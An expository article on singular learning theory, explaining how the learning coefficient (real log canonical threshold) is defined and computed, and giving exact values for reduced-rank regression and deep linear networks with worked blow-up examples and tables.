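# Known learning coefficients of linear networks, matrix factorizations, mixtures, graphical models and small neural networks

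## What a learning coefficient is and how its value is found

The learning coefficient, written λ, is a positive rational number that measures how complex a statistical model is in Bayesian inference. For a model with d parameters, it equals d/2 when exactly one parameter setting gives the true distribution and the fit worsens quadratically in every direction away from that setting. This d/2 is the coefficient of log n in the penalty of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where n is the number of observations.

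Many useful models break the assumption. If a neural network has one more hidden unit than it needs, the extra unit's output weight can be zero, and its input weights can then take any value without affecting the network's output. Similarly, when the data come from a single normal distribution, a mixture of two can match it with two identical components and any split of the weight between them. Statisticians call such models singular and the others regular. In a singular model, λ is at most d/2 under an ordinary prior, and often much smaller.

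Sumio Watanabe developed the theory that covers both kinds. It shows that λ equals the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), an invariant from algebraic geometry. The theory gives a method for finding λ but no general formula, so mathematicians have had to work out the value for each family of models separately. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) lists neural networks, matrix factorizations, mixtures, Boltzmann machines, Markov models and topic models among the families with results.

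### The divergence K and the two formulas

A model here consists of distributions p(x|w), indexed by a parameter w with d coordinates, and a prior density π(w) on a compact set of parameters. The data are n independent draws from a true distribution q(x), which the model can represent exactly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence

K(w) = ∫ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x|w)] dx

is zero at the true parameters, where p(x|w) = q(x), and positive everywhere else. How K rises from zero near those parameters, together with the prior there, determines λ.

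The formal definition uses the zeta function

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^(−z) π(w) dw.

At z = 0 this integral is 1. As z grows, K^(−z) increases near the true parameters, and the integral first diverges at z = λ. The function has an analytic continuation to the rest of the complex plane, and Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, shows that its poles are positive rational numbers. So λ is the smallest pole, and its order is the multiplicity m.

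The learning coefficient λ can also be understood through volume, since the prior probability of the region where K(w) < ε shrinks like ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε goes to zero. A small λ therefore means that a comparatively large share of the parameters is almost right.

Two results connect this number to data. The first concerns the free energy, F_n = −log ∫ p(X₁|w)⋯p(X_n|w) π(w) dw, which is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model and prior together assign to the whole sample. A Bayesian who compares models prefers the one with the smaller free energy. Watanabe's expansion is

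F_n = n S_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where S_n is the empirical entropy, the average of −log q(X_i) over the sample. The first term is the same for every model that contains the true distribution, so λ log n decides between them once n is large. The reason for the expansion is easiest to see with the random log-likelihood ratio replaced by its mean, which turns the integral into ∫ exp(−nK(w)) π(w) dw. Only parameters with K below roughly 1/n contribute much, and their prior mass is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of that mass is the penalty.

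The second result concerns prediction. The Bayesian generalization error G_n is the divergence from the true distribution to the predictive distribution, which averages p(x|w) over the posterior. Its expected value is

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n).

This result is consistent with the free energy formula. The expected error equals the expected increase in free energy from one more observation, minus that observation's entropy, and λ log(n+1) − λ log n is about λ/n. The result holds when predictions are averaged over the posterior. The error of a singular model can behave quite differently when predictions use a single fitted parameter, as in maximum likelihood. Watanabe proves both the error result and the free energy formula for analytic K, under a condition that bounds the variance of the log-likelihood ratio by its mean.

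In a regular model, these formulas reduce to the classical penalty. The true parameter is unique, the matrix of second derivatives of K is positive definite there, and the prior is positive. A linear change of coordinates brings K close to w₁² + … + w_d². The region K < ε is then nearly a ball of radius √ε, with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The zeta function gives the same λ, because in polar coordinates it contains ∫ ρ^(d−1−2z) dρ near ρ = 0, which first diverges at z = d/2.

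### Reading λ from a product of powers

With one variable and a uniform prior on [0, 1], the divergence K = w² gives ζ(z) = ∫₀¹ w^(−2z) dw = 1/(1 − 2z). The integral converges only for z below 1/2, but the fraction is defined for every z except 1/2, where it has a pole. *The Exact Asymptotic Form of Bayesian Generalization Error in Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2020) uses this example, with the opposite sign of z, to explain analytic continuation.

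The same calculation covers any product of powers. Let K = w₁^κ₁ ⋯ w_d^κ_d near the origin, and let the prior be proportional to w₁^τ₁ ⋯ w_d^τ_d, with absolute values where a coordinate is negative. The integral splits into d one-dimensional integrals, and the j-th equals 1/(τ_j + 1 − κ_j z) up to a constant. Hence

λ = the smallest of the ratios (τ_j + 1)/κ_j,
m = the number of coordinates that attain it.

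Coordinates with κ_j = 0 drop out. An extra factor in K or the prior that stays between two positive constants changes neither number.

For K = a²b² with a uniform prior on the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, ζ(z) = 1/(1 − 2z)², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Up to bounded factors, this K is the divergence of a network with a single redundant tanh unit whose input weight is a and whose output weight is b. The true parameters form the two axes, and the region K < ε around them is much larger than the disc a² + b² < ε. For ε = 10⁻⁶, the region fills about 0.8% of the square and the disc about 0.00008%, some ten thousand times less. At n = 1000, the penalty ½ log n − log log n is about 1.5, compared with 6.9 for a regular model with two parameters, leaving aside the bounded term in each.

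The function K = a² + b⁴ is not a product of powers of a and b, so the rule does not apply yet. Blow-ups are changes of coordinates that make it apply. To blow up the origin of the plane, we cover its neighbourhood with two charts, writing b as a multiple of a in one and a as a multiple of b in the other. The map from the new coordinates to the old is one-to-one away from the origin, and the origin is replaced by a line whose points are the directions through it. The substitution also multiplies the integrand by the Jacobian determinant, and powers of the coordinates in that determinant enter the rule in the same way as powers in the prior.

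In the first chart a = u and b = uv, so K = u²(1 + u²v⁴), and the factor in brackets is never zero. In the second chart a = uv and b = v, so K = v²(u² + v²), and the factor in brackets is zero at u = v = 0. A second blow-up at that point replaces this chart with two new ones. In each of the three final charts, K is a product of powers of the coordinates times a factor that is never zero.

| Substitution | K | Jacobian | Ratios |
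|---|---|---|---|
| a = u, b = uv | u²(1 + u²v⁴) | u | u: 2/2 = 1 |
| a = s²t, b = st | s⁴t²(1 + t²) | s²t | s: 3/4; t: 2/2 = 1 |
| a = st², b = t | t⁴(1 + s²) | t² | t: 3/4 |

The smallest ratio is 3/4, and no chart has two coordinates that attain it, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A mixture of two unit-variance normal distributions also has λ = 3/4 when the data come from a single such distribution.

Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that finitely many blow-ups suffice for any analytic K. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of the blow-up of a set where c coordinates vanish. The blow-up has c charts. In the i-th chart, the other c − 1 coordinates acquire a factor x_i, and the Jacobian is x_i^(c−1). If the lowest-order terms of K are the squares of those c coordinates, the ratio is c/2.

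If K = w² and the prior is proportional to w^(φ−1) on w ≥ 0, where φ > 0, then ζ(z) is proportional to ∫₀¹ w^(φ−1−2z) dw = 1/(φ − 2z), so λ = φ/2 and m = 1. Dirichlet priors on the weights of a mixture contain such powers. When φ = 1, the prior is flat and λ has the regular value 1/2. When φ = 3, the prior density is zero at the true parameter and λ rises to 3/2. When φ = 1/2, the density diverges there and λ falls to 1/4.

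A prior that stays between two positive constants near a true parameter has no effect on λ. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) proves this by bounding the zeta integral above and below with multiples of the integral for a flat prior. The bound λ ≤ d/2 requires the prior to be positive at a true parameter in the interior of the domain. Watanabe points out that with Jeffreys' prior, a common "objective" choice whose density is zero at singularities, λ is at least d/2 and the singular model loses its advantage.

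### Rules for larger models

Blowing up the divergence K directly is rarely practical, since K usually contains logarithms and integrals. Most derivations first replace it with a simpler function. If c₁K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ c₂K₁ for positive constants c₁ and c₂, then K₁ and K₂ have the same λ and m. Lin uses this for models with finitely many outcomes. When every outcome has positive true probability q_i, K lies between positive constant multiples of Σ (p_i(w) − q_i)² near the true parameters. For regression with Gaussian noise, K is half the mean squared difference between the model's function and the true one, divided by the noise variance. Aoyagi shows that when this difference is a polynomial in the inputs, K can be replaced by the sum of the polynomial's squared coefficients. The distribution of the inputs then does not affect λ, provided that it has positive density on a region of positive volume.

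If K is a sum of squares f₁² + … + f_r², then λ depends only on the ideal generated by the f_i, which is the set of all combinations h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r with analytic coefficients h_i. If g₁, …, g_s generate the same ideal, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each sum of squares by a multiple of the other, so λ is the same for both. For instance, (a + b²)² + b⁴ and a² + b⁴ both have λ = 3/4, because a is the difference of a + b² and b², so the two pairs of functions generate the same ideal. We can therefore discard any function that is a combination of the others, which reduces the infinitely many Taylor coefficients of a smooth network to a finite list.

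If K(u, v) = K₁(u) + K₂(v) and the prior also factors, the integral of exp(−nK) is a product of two integrals, so λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. For a² + b⁴, this gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 without the blow-up. If K is instead the product K₁(u)K₂(v), the zeta functions multiply, so λ is the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂. When λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the multiplicities add, as they did for a²b².

The local learning coefficient at a true parameter is the coefficient computed from a small neighbourhood of it, and it usually varies among the true parameters of a singular model. The global λ is the smallest local coefficient. *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models* (2010) applies the reasoning behind this by splitting the integral into finitely many pieces around chosen points and resolving each. The pieces have sizes n^(−λ_k) (log n)^(m_k−1), so for large n the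 piece with the smallest λ_k dominates the sum, and if several share that λ_k, the one with the largest m_k dominates. For example, when K = a²b⁴, points on the line a = 0 away from the origin have coefficient 1/2, while points on the line b = 0, including the origin, have coefficient 1/4, so the global value is 1/4.

Local coefficients also matter at finite sample size n. Watanabe writes the free energy as the minimum, over regions of parameter space, of nL_k + λ_k log n, where L_k is the lowest expected loss in region k and λ_k is the region's learning coefficient. A region with slightly higher loss but a smaller coefficient can therefore hold most of the posterior when n is small and lose it as n grows. If the model contains the true distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates near the true parameter with the smallest coefficient.

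No blow-up is needed where the true parameters form a smooth set and K has a positive second derivative in every direction across it. If the set has codimension c, so that c independent directions lead away from it, suitable coordinates make K equivalent to x₁² + … + x_c². The local coefficient is then c/2, and m = 1. Graziani (2026) proves this in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, using the same polar coordinates that give d/2 in the regular case. For K = (ab − 1)², the true parameters form a hyperbola of codimension 1, so λ = 1/2. The formula can fail without the second-derivative condition. In the earlier example K = a²b⁴, the line b = 0 also has codimension 1, but the first three derivatives of K across it are zero, and the coefficient is 1/4 instead of 1/2.

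### Exact values and upper bounds

An exact λ is the minimum ratio over every true parameter, every chart above it and every coordinate in the chart. Any single ratio is therefore only an upper bound until someone has ruled out a smaller one. In the table for a² + b⁴, the first chart alone gives 1, which is d/2 and would suggest that the singularity has no effect. Leaving out some of the true parameters can also give too large a value. For K = a²b⁴, a calculation on the line a = 0 away from the origin gives twice the true value.

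Many published values are bounds for this reason. One bound needs only first derivatives. Suppose K is equivalent to a sum of squares of functions whose Jacobian matrix has rank k at a true parameter in the interior, where the prior is positive. Then λ ≤ (d + k)/4, a corollary of Lin's that Graziani applies to polynomial networks. In suitable coordinates, K grows quadratically in k directions, which contribute k/2 to the bound, and no faster than a fourth power in the other d − k, which contribute (d − k)/4. The bound is exact for both a²b² (k = 0) and a² + b⁴ (k = 1). In larger models K may be flatter still, so λ may be below the bound.

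Another method uses the Newton polyhedron, which is the region above and to the right of the convex hull of the generators' exponents, plotted as points. For the generators a and b², the points are (1, 0) and (0, 2). The diagonal (t, t) enters the region at t = 2/3, so the learning coefficient is 1/(2t) = 3/4. Lin proves that the method gives an upper bound for any ideal, and the exact value if the ideal is generated by monomials or, more generally, meets a nondegeneracy condition. Aoyagi writes that learning models are hard to analyze partly because such conditions fail and the singularities are not isolated points.

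Turning an upper bound into an exact value requires resolving K at all true parameters or finding a matching lower bound. The comparison rule supplies lower bounds: if K is everywhere at least a positive multiple of a simpler function, its λ is at least that function's λ. Finding where the coefficient is lowest is a separate problem. Lin conjectured that, under a positive prior, this happens where K vanishes to the highest order. A result of Aoyagi's, used by Drton and colleagues, gives the location in one common case. If the generators are homogeneous in a group of variables and the prior meets suitable conditions, the coefficient is lowest where every variable in that group is zero.

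At an edge of the parameter set, restricting a neighbourhood to the part inside the domain can raise the local coefficient but never lower it. For K = xy² near the origin, Lin gives λ = 2/3 on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y and λ = 1/2 on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x. Mixing weights and other probabilities have such edges, so the calculation must include the inequalities that define the domain.

Simulation provides an independent check on λ. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, estimates λ from the variance of the log-likelihood under a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. For the two-component normal mixture with λ = 3/4, the mean estimate over 1000 simulated samples was 0.835 at n = 50 and 0.764 at n = 1000. A single estimate at n = 1000 had a standard deviation of about 0.14, so it cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring candidates such as 3/4 and 1. Imai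 also reports that when the exact values are unavailable, users of the singular BIC (sBIC), a model-selection criterion built on λ and m, insert an upper bound for λ and set m to 1.

### Conventions that change the number

Watanabe and Imai define the zeta function with K^z instead of K^(−z). The largest pole is then −λ, and nothing else changes.

Definitions of the RLCT also differ by a factor of 2. Lin, Graziani, and Drton et al. define the RLCT of an ideal through (f₁² + … + f_r²)^(−z/2). Halving the exponent doubles the pole, so their RLCT is 2λ, twice the learning coefficient. For example, Drton et al. assign a linear subspace of codimension c the threshold c, while the learning coefficient is c/2. Aoyagi does not halve the exponent, so the threshold is λ. The multiplicity is the same in both conventions.

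Algebraic geometers have mostly studied the complex log canonical threshold, which can differ from the real one even after adjusting for factors of 2. *Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) explains the difference using the blown-up space. Each threshold is the smallest of a set of ratios, one for each surface where the transformed function vanishes, but the real threshold includes only surfaces that contain real points. For a² + b² + c², blowing up the origin gives 3/2, the regular value for three parameters. Over the complex numbers, the function also vanishes on a cone away from the origin, with ratio 1, so the complex threshold is 1. Kosta and Windisch prove that the two thresholds and their multiplicities agree for products of real linear forms, such as a²b². For other functions, a complex threshold from the literature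 is only a lower bound on the real one.

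## Reduced-rank regression: a linear network with one hidden layer

Reduced-rank regression is linear regression with several outputs and a limit on the rank of the coefficient matrix. It predicts M outputs from N inputs by

y = ABx + noise,

where B has size H×N, A has size M×H, and the noise is standard normal. The product AB has rank at most H. The model is also the simplest neural network with a hidden layer: B computes H hidden units from the inputs, A computes the outputs from the hidden units, and there is no activation function in between. The network has d = H(M + N) parameters. H may be larger than M and N, although the rank limit then has no effect.

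The true distribution has the same form, with a fixed matrix C of rank r ≤ H in place of AB. Because the noise is Gaussian, K is equivalent to ‖AB − C‖², the sum of the squared entries of AB − C, if the inputs vary in all N directions. If the prior is positive at the true parameters, λ then depends only on M, N, H and the rank r of C.

The model is singular even without redundant hidden units. For any invertible H×H matrix G, the matrices AG and G⁻¹B have the same product as A and B. When r = H, these substitutions generate all the true parameters from any one of them, and the true parameters form a smooth set of dimension H². When r < H, there are more true parameters, and they form several sets that intersect.

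### The theorem

K. Watanabe and S. Watanabe published upper bounds on λ for this model in 2003. Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, then found the exact value for every choice of the four integers. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, restates the theorem with these cases:

| Condition | λ | m |
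|---|---|---|
| Balanced, M + N + H + r even | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)²]/8 | 1 |
| Balanced, M + N + H + r odd | [2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)² + 1]/8 | 2 |
| M + H < N + r | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| N + H < M + r | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| M + N < H + r | MN/2 | 1 |

The dimensions are balanced when N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N. Exchanging M and N leaves λ unchanged, so a network with 3 inputs and 5 outputs has the same coefficient as one with 5 inputs and 3 outputs. Aoyagi later extended the exact result to linear networks with more layers.

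The cases are easier to understand after subtracting r from each size. Let M′ = M − r, N′ = N − r and H′ = H − r, so that H′ is the number of redundant hidden units. The balanced case is then the one in which none of M′, N′ and H′ exceeds the sum of the other two. In every case

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ₀,

where λ₀ is the coefficient of a network with sizes M′, N′ and H′ whose true matrix is zero. Outside the balanced case, λ₀ is half the product of the two smallest sizes. In the balanced case it is

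λ₀ = [2M′N′ + 2M′H′ + 2N′H′ − M′² − N′² − H′²]/8,

plus 1/8 if M′ + N′ + H′ is odd.

The set of M×N matrices of rank r has dimension r(M + N − r). If the network has no redundant units, λ₀ = 0 and λ = H(M + N − H)/2, so it has the same penalty as a regular model with H(M + N − H) parameters. This count is H² less than d, because the H² entries of G have no effect on the product.

### Sorting the true parameters by rank

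Suppose C = 0, so the true parameters are the pairs with AB = 0. Every column of B then lies in the kernel of A, the set of vectors that A maps to zero. If A has rank k, its kernel has dimension H − k, so B has rank at most H − k.

The M×H matrices of rank k have codimension (M − k)(H − k) among all M×H matrices. Placing one column of B in the kernel takes k further conditions, and B has N columns. The pairs in which A has rank k therefore have codimension

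c_k = kN + (M − k)(H − k).

Where B has rank exactly H − k, these pairs form a smooth set and K rises quadratically in all c_k directions away from it. The local coefficient there is c_k/2.

For 2×2 matrices (M = N = H = 2), this gives three sets:

| Rank of A | Rank of B | Codimension | Local coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The largest set is the one where both matrices have rank 1. A has three degrees of freedom, as any 2×2 matrix of rank 1 does, and B adds two more, because each of its columns is a multiple of the one direction that A maps to zero. The set therefore has dimension 5 in an eight-dimensional parameter space, so its codimension is 3 and λ ≤ 3/2.

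The table omits the pairs whose ranks add up to less than 2, such as A = B = 0. These points are limits of pairs with both ranks equal to 1, so their coefficients are at most 3/2. To rule out anything smaller, we blow up the set A = 0. In one chart, the top-left entry of A is u and the other entries are multiples of it:

A = u × (1, p; q, s),

with a semicolon between the rows. Write b₁ and b₂ for the rows of B. The first row of AB is u(b₁ + pb₂). Let c = b₁ + pb₂ replace b₁ as a coordinate, and let t = s − pq replace s. The second row of AB is then u(qc + tb₂), and the ideal rule lets us drop the multiple of c. Hence K is equivalent to

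u²(‖c‖² + t²‖b₂‖²).

The Jacobian is u³, so the ratio for u is 4/2 = 2. Next we blow up the set where three coordinates, t and both entries of c, are zero, which gives the ratio 3/2. In the charts where the new coordinate v comes from an entry of c, the remaining factor is never zero. In the chart with t = v and c = vc′, K becomes u²v²(‖c′‖² + ‖b₂‖²), and a last blow-up, of the set where all four entries of c′ and b₂ are zero, gives the ratio 4/2 = 2. Other choices of the leading entry of A give the same ratios by symmetry.

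The smallest ratio is 3/2 and only one coordinate attains it, so λ = 3/2 and m = 1. The theorem gives the same value of λ, (2·2·4 − 0 − 4)/8 = 12/8 = 3/2. Half the parameter count is 4, so at n = 1000 the BIC penalty with all eight parameters is about 27.6, while the penalty λ log n is about 10.4.

For 3×3 matrices, the codimensions for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 7, 7 and 9. Two sets tie for the largest: A has rank 1 and B rank 2 in one, and the ranks are the other way round in the other. They meet where both matrices have rank 1. Near such a point, suitable coordinates make K equivalent to

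x₁² + … + x₅² + (a₁² + a₂²)(b₁² + b₂²).

The set a₁ = a₂ = 0 belongs to one of the two families and b₁ = b₂ = 0 to the other. Each factor of the product has coefficient 1, so the product has coefficient 1 and multiplicity 2. The five squares add 5/2, which gives λ = 7/2 and m = 2, compared with d/2 = 9. Where the two sets cross, λ is still half the codimension of each, but the higher multiplicity subtracts log log n from the free energy. At n = 1000 this reduces the penalty from about 24.2 to 22.2.

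### The general proof

A general proof first removes the rank of the true matrix and then repeats the blow-ups of the 2×2 case.

We choose coordinates for the inputs and outputs in which C has an r×r identity block in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Near any true parameter, a suitable G brings the top-left r×r blocks of A and B close to the identity. The matrix AB − C has r(M + N − r) entries in its first r rows or first r columns. Their first derivatives are linearly independent, so these entries can serve as coordinates. By the ideal rule, we can subtract combinations of them from the other entries. After one more change of coordinates, the other entries form the product of an M′×H′ matrix and an H′×N′ matrix. The two groups of functions share no coordinates, so their coefficients add, which gives the formula λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ₀.

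The remaining case is C = 0, where we again write M, N and H for the sizes. Each round of blow-ups makes one entry of A equal to 1, up to a common factor. We use that entry to separate one row from B, as we did with b₁ + pb₂ above, and to replace A with a matrix that has one row and one column fewer. After k rounds there are k separate rows of N entries each, and the remainder of A has size (M − k)×(H − k). The next blow-up is centred on the set where the entries of these rows and of the remainder are all zero. It involves c_k = kN + (M − k)(H − k) coordinates, and the new coordinate appears squared in K, so its ratio is c_k/2.

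The process stops after min(M, H) rounds, when nothing of A is left. Near points where A is not zero it starts at a later round, so no new ratios appear. Therefore, for C = 0,

λ = ½ min over k of [kN + (M − k)(H − k)], for k = 0, 1, …, min(M, H),

and m is the number of values of k that attain the minimum. The candidate ratios are exactly half the codimensions found by sorting the true parameters by the rank of A.

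All the cases of the theorem follow from this formula. The expression in brackets is a parabola in k with its minimum at k* = (M + H − N)/2. If N > M + H, then k* is negative, so the smallest value in the allowed range is at k = 0, where A = 0, and λ = MH/2. If M > N + H, it is at k = H, and λ = HN/2. If H > M + N, it is at k = M, and λ = MN/2. In the balanced case, k* lies within the allowed range. When M + H − N is even, k* is an integer and gives the formula without the extra 1/8. When M + H − N is odd, the integers on either side of k* give the same value, which is 1/4 above the minimum of the parabola. Halving this 1/4 gives the extra 1/8, and m = 2 because two integers attain the smallest value.

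### Why extra hidden units stop adding to λ

With four inputs, four outputs and a true matrix of zero, the theorem gives:

| H | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1 | 24 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 32 |

The first hidden unit adds 2 to λ, the second and third add 1.5 each, the fourth and fifth add 1 each, and the sixth and seventh add 0.5 each. After that, λ stays at 8 no matter how many hidden units are added. With 100 hidden units, d/2 is 400. At n = 1000, the BIC penalty would then be about 2763, which is about 50 times the Bayesian penalty of 55.

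A single unit has no effect on the output if its four input weights or its four output weights are all zero. Either case imposes four conditions, so the unit contributes 4/2 = 2. If every unit had to vanish separately, λ would be 2H. But units can cancel one another, since AB is zero whenever the columns of B lie in the kernel of A. Each added unit gives the others more ways to cancel, so it adds less to λ than the units before it. Cancellation is impossible when all entries of A and B must be non-negative. For that case, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (Hayashi and Watanabe, 2016) gives λ = H·min(M, N)/2 when the true matrix is zero. At H = 8 this is 16, compared with 8 when negative entries are allowed.

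λ cannot exceed MN/2, because AB has only MN entries and so at most MN independent conditions separate the true parameters from those around them. This bound is the coefficient of ordinary linear regression with an unrestricted M×N matrix. In a wide layer, A typically has full rank M, so changing B can move all MN entries of the product independently. Another hidden unit then adds M + N parameters, but also M + N directions in which the product can stay equal to C, so λ stays the same. If r is smaller than both M and N, λ reaches MN/2 at H = M + N − r − 1, which is 7 in the table.

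Part of the gap between λ and d/2 comes from the freedom to choose G. For H = 4, subtracting the H² = 16 entries of G from the 32 parameters leaves 16, so half the parameter count falls from 16 to 8. The further drop from 8 to λ = 6 occurs because the true matrix is zero.

### Why a simpler truth costs less

In this table, H = 4, the network again has four inputs and four outputs, and the true rank r varies. The second column gives r(M + N − r)/2, the part of λ that the true rank fixes. The third gives λ₀, the coefficient of the remaining square matrices of size 4 − r.

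| r | r(8 − r)/2 | λ₀ | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The values 3.5 and 1.5 for λ₀ come from the 3×3 and 2×2 cases above. For r = 3, the remaining matrices are single numbers a and b, and λ₀ is 1/2, the learning coefficient of a²b².

The weights of the hidden units that reproduce a nonzero part of C must take particular values, up to the choice of G, and K rises quadratically as they move away from those values. Where C is zero, the product only has to be small, which can happen because A is small, B is small, or the units nearly cancel. A larger share of the parameters therefore nearly reproduces C when C has low rank. As r grows from 0 to 1, the fixed part increases by 3.5 and λ₀ decreases by 2.5, so λ rises by 1.

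The effect is larger when the sizes are unequal. With ten inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, d/2 = 12, and λ is 2, 6 and 10 for r = 0, 1 and 2. When C = 0, setting the four entries of A to zero is enough to reproduce C, which leaves the twenty entries of B free. When C has rank 2, the network needs both hidden units, and the input weights of both matter.

This dependence on r complicates model selection, because the analyst often wants to find the true rank, but the penalty for each H depends on it. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, call this a paradox of circular reasoning. They add that inserting an estimate of the true distribution into λ does not solve the problem, because λ is not a continuous function of the true distribution. In the 4×4 example, λ is 6 when C is exactly zero and 7 when C has rank 1, however small its entries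 are. An estimated C almost always has the largest rank the model allows, so it would give λ = 8 in both cases. Their singular BIC instead averages the approximations for different possible true ranks, with weights that depend on the data.

The jump in λ describes the limit as n goes to infinity. At a given sample size, the free energy changes gradually with the singular value. If the singular value is far below 1/√n, C is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the free energy stays close to its value for C = 0.

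### Simulations and general bounds

Since the values are exact, researchers use reduced-rank regression to test estimators and bounds meant for harder models. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) considers a network with three inputs, four outputs, three hidden units and a true matrix of rank 3. The theorem gives λ = 6, and the numerical estimate is 6.329. This is an easy test because the network has no redundant units and its true parameters form a smooth set.

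The experiments in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) include redundant units. They use six inputs, six outputs, a true matrix of rank 3 and 500 observations, with H from 1 to 6. Networks with one or two hidden units cannot represent the true distribution, so the theorem does not apply to them. For the others it gives:

| H | λ | Expected Bayesian error λ/n | d/(2n) |
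|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 17 | 0.034 | 0.072 |

Doubling the hidden layer from three units to six raises the expected error by about a quarter, while the parameter count doubles.

Comparing general upper bounds with the theorem also shows where they exceed the exact λ. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) plots its bound for reduced-rank regression alongside the exact λ and d/2. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) calculates coefficients at points where the set of true parameters is smooth, and recovers the known λ in one case of reduced-rank regression.

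*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a bound for singular points of networks with many kinds of activation function. For a linear network it reduces to r(M + N − r)/2 plus half the smallest of the products M′H′, N′H′ and M′N′. This is exact outside the balanced case. When the true matrix is zero, the bound gives 2 instead of 3/2 for 2×2 matrices, and 8 instead of 6 for 4×4 matrices. The three products are the codimensions c_k at the ends of the range of k, where A is zero or has the largest rank its size allows. In both examples the smallest codimension occurs at an intermediate rank, which the bound leaves out.

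## Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It predicts

y = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁x + noise,

where the noise is again standard normal. Let h₀ be the number of inputs, h_L the number of outputs, and h₁, …, h_(L−1) the widths of the hidden layers, so that A_i has size h_i×h_(i−1). The network has d = h₀h₁ + h₁h₂ + … + h_(L−1)h_L parameters. Ordinary linear regression is the case L = 1, and reduced-rank regression is the case L = 2.

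The product of the matrices is always a single h_L×h₀ matrix, so extra layers do not let the network represent any new function. They only change how many parameter settings give each function, and deep linear networks isolate this effect of depth from the others. Aoyagi found the exact λ in 2024 for every number of layers and every choice of widths.

The assumptions are the same as in the two-layer case. The true map is a fixed matrix C of rank r, no layer is narrower than r, and the prior is positive at the true parameters. K is then equivalent to ‖A_L⋯A₁ − C‖².

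### Aoyagi's formula

The formula uses the excess widths e_i = h_i − r, one for each of the L + 1 layers, counting the inputs and the outputs as layers. In a hidden layer, the excess width is the number of redundant units. Only the narrower layers matter, apart from one term for the inputs and outputs. Aoyagi defines the relevant set by inequalities, and a short procedure finds it:

1. Sort the excess widths and select the two smallest.
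2. Let S be the sum of the selected excess widths and ℓ their number minus one. If the next excess width is at most S/ℓ, add it to the selection and repeat this step.
3. Otherwise stop.

Let a be the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, or ℓ itself if the remainder is zero. Then

λ = r(h₀ + h_L − r)/2 + λ₀,
λ₀ = S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ Σ e_j² + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),
m = a(ℓ − a) + 1,

where the sum runs over the selected layers. If some layer has exactly r units, λ₀ = 0 and m = 1.

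For example, a network with 10 inputs, hidden layers of 6, 5 and 9 units, 7 outputs and a true map of rank 2 has sorted excess widths 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The first two give S/ℓ = 7, which is greater than 5, so the 5 is included. Now S = 12 and ℓ = 2, so S/ℓ = 6, which is less than 7, and the procedure stops. This gives λ₀ = 144/8 − 50/4 = 5.5. The other term is 2(10 + 7 − 2)/2 = 15, so λ = 20.5, compared with d/2 = 99. Adding units to the hidden layer of 9 would increase d but leave λ unchanged.

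With L = 1, the procedure selects both layers and λ = h₀h₁/2, the regular value for linear regression. With L = 2, it selects all three layers when no excess width exceeds the sum of the other two, which is the balanced case of reduced-rank regression. The first two terms of λ₀ then expand to the earlier formula. If S is odd, then a = 1 and m = 2, so the last term gives the extra 1/8. Outside the balanced case, the procedure selects only two layers and λ₀ is half the product of their excess widths, as in the earlier theorem.

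### Half the codimension

*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) shows that λ is half the codimension of the set of true parameters, which is not obvious from Aoyagi's formula. That set can consist of several pieces of different dimensions, and its codimension is that of the piece of largest dimension. For two matrices, the minimum over ranks in the previous section already had this form.

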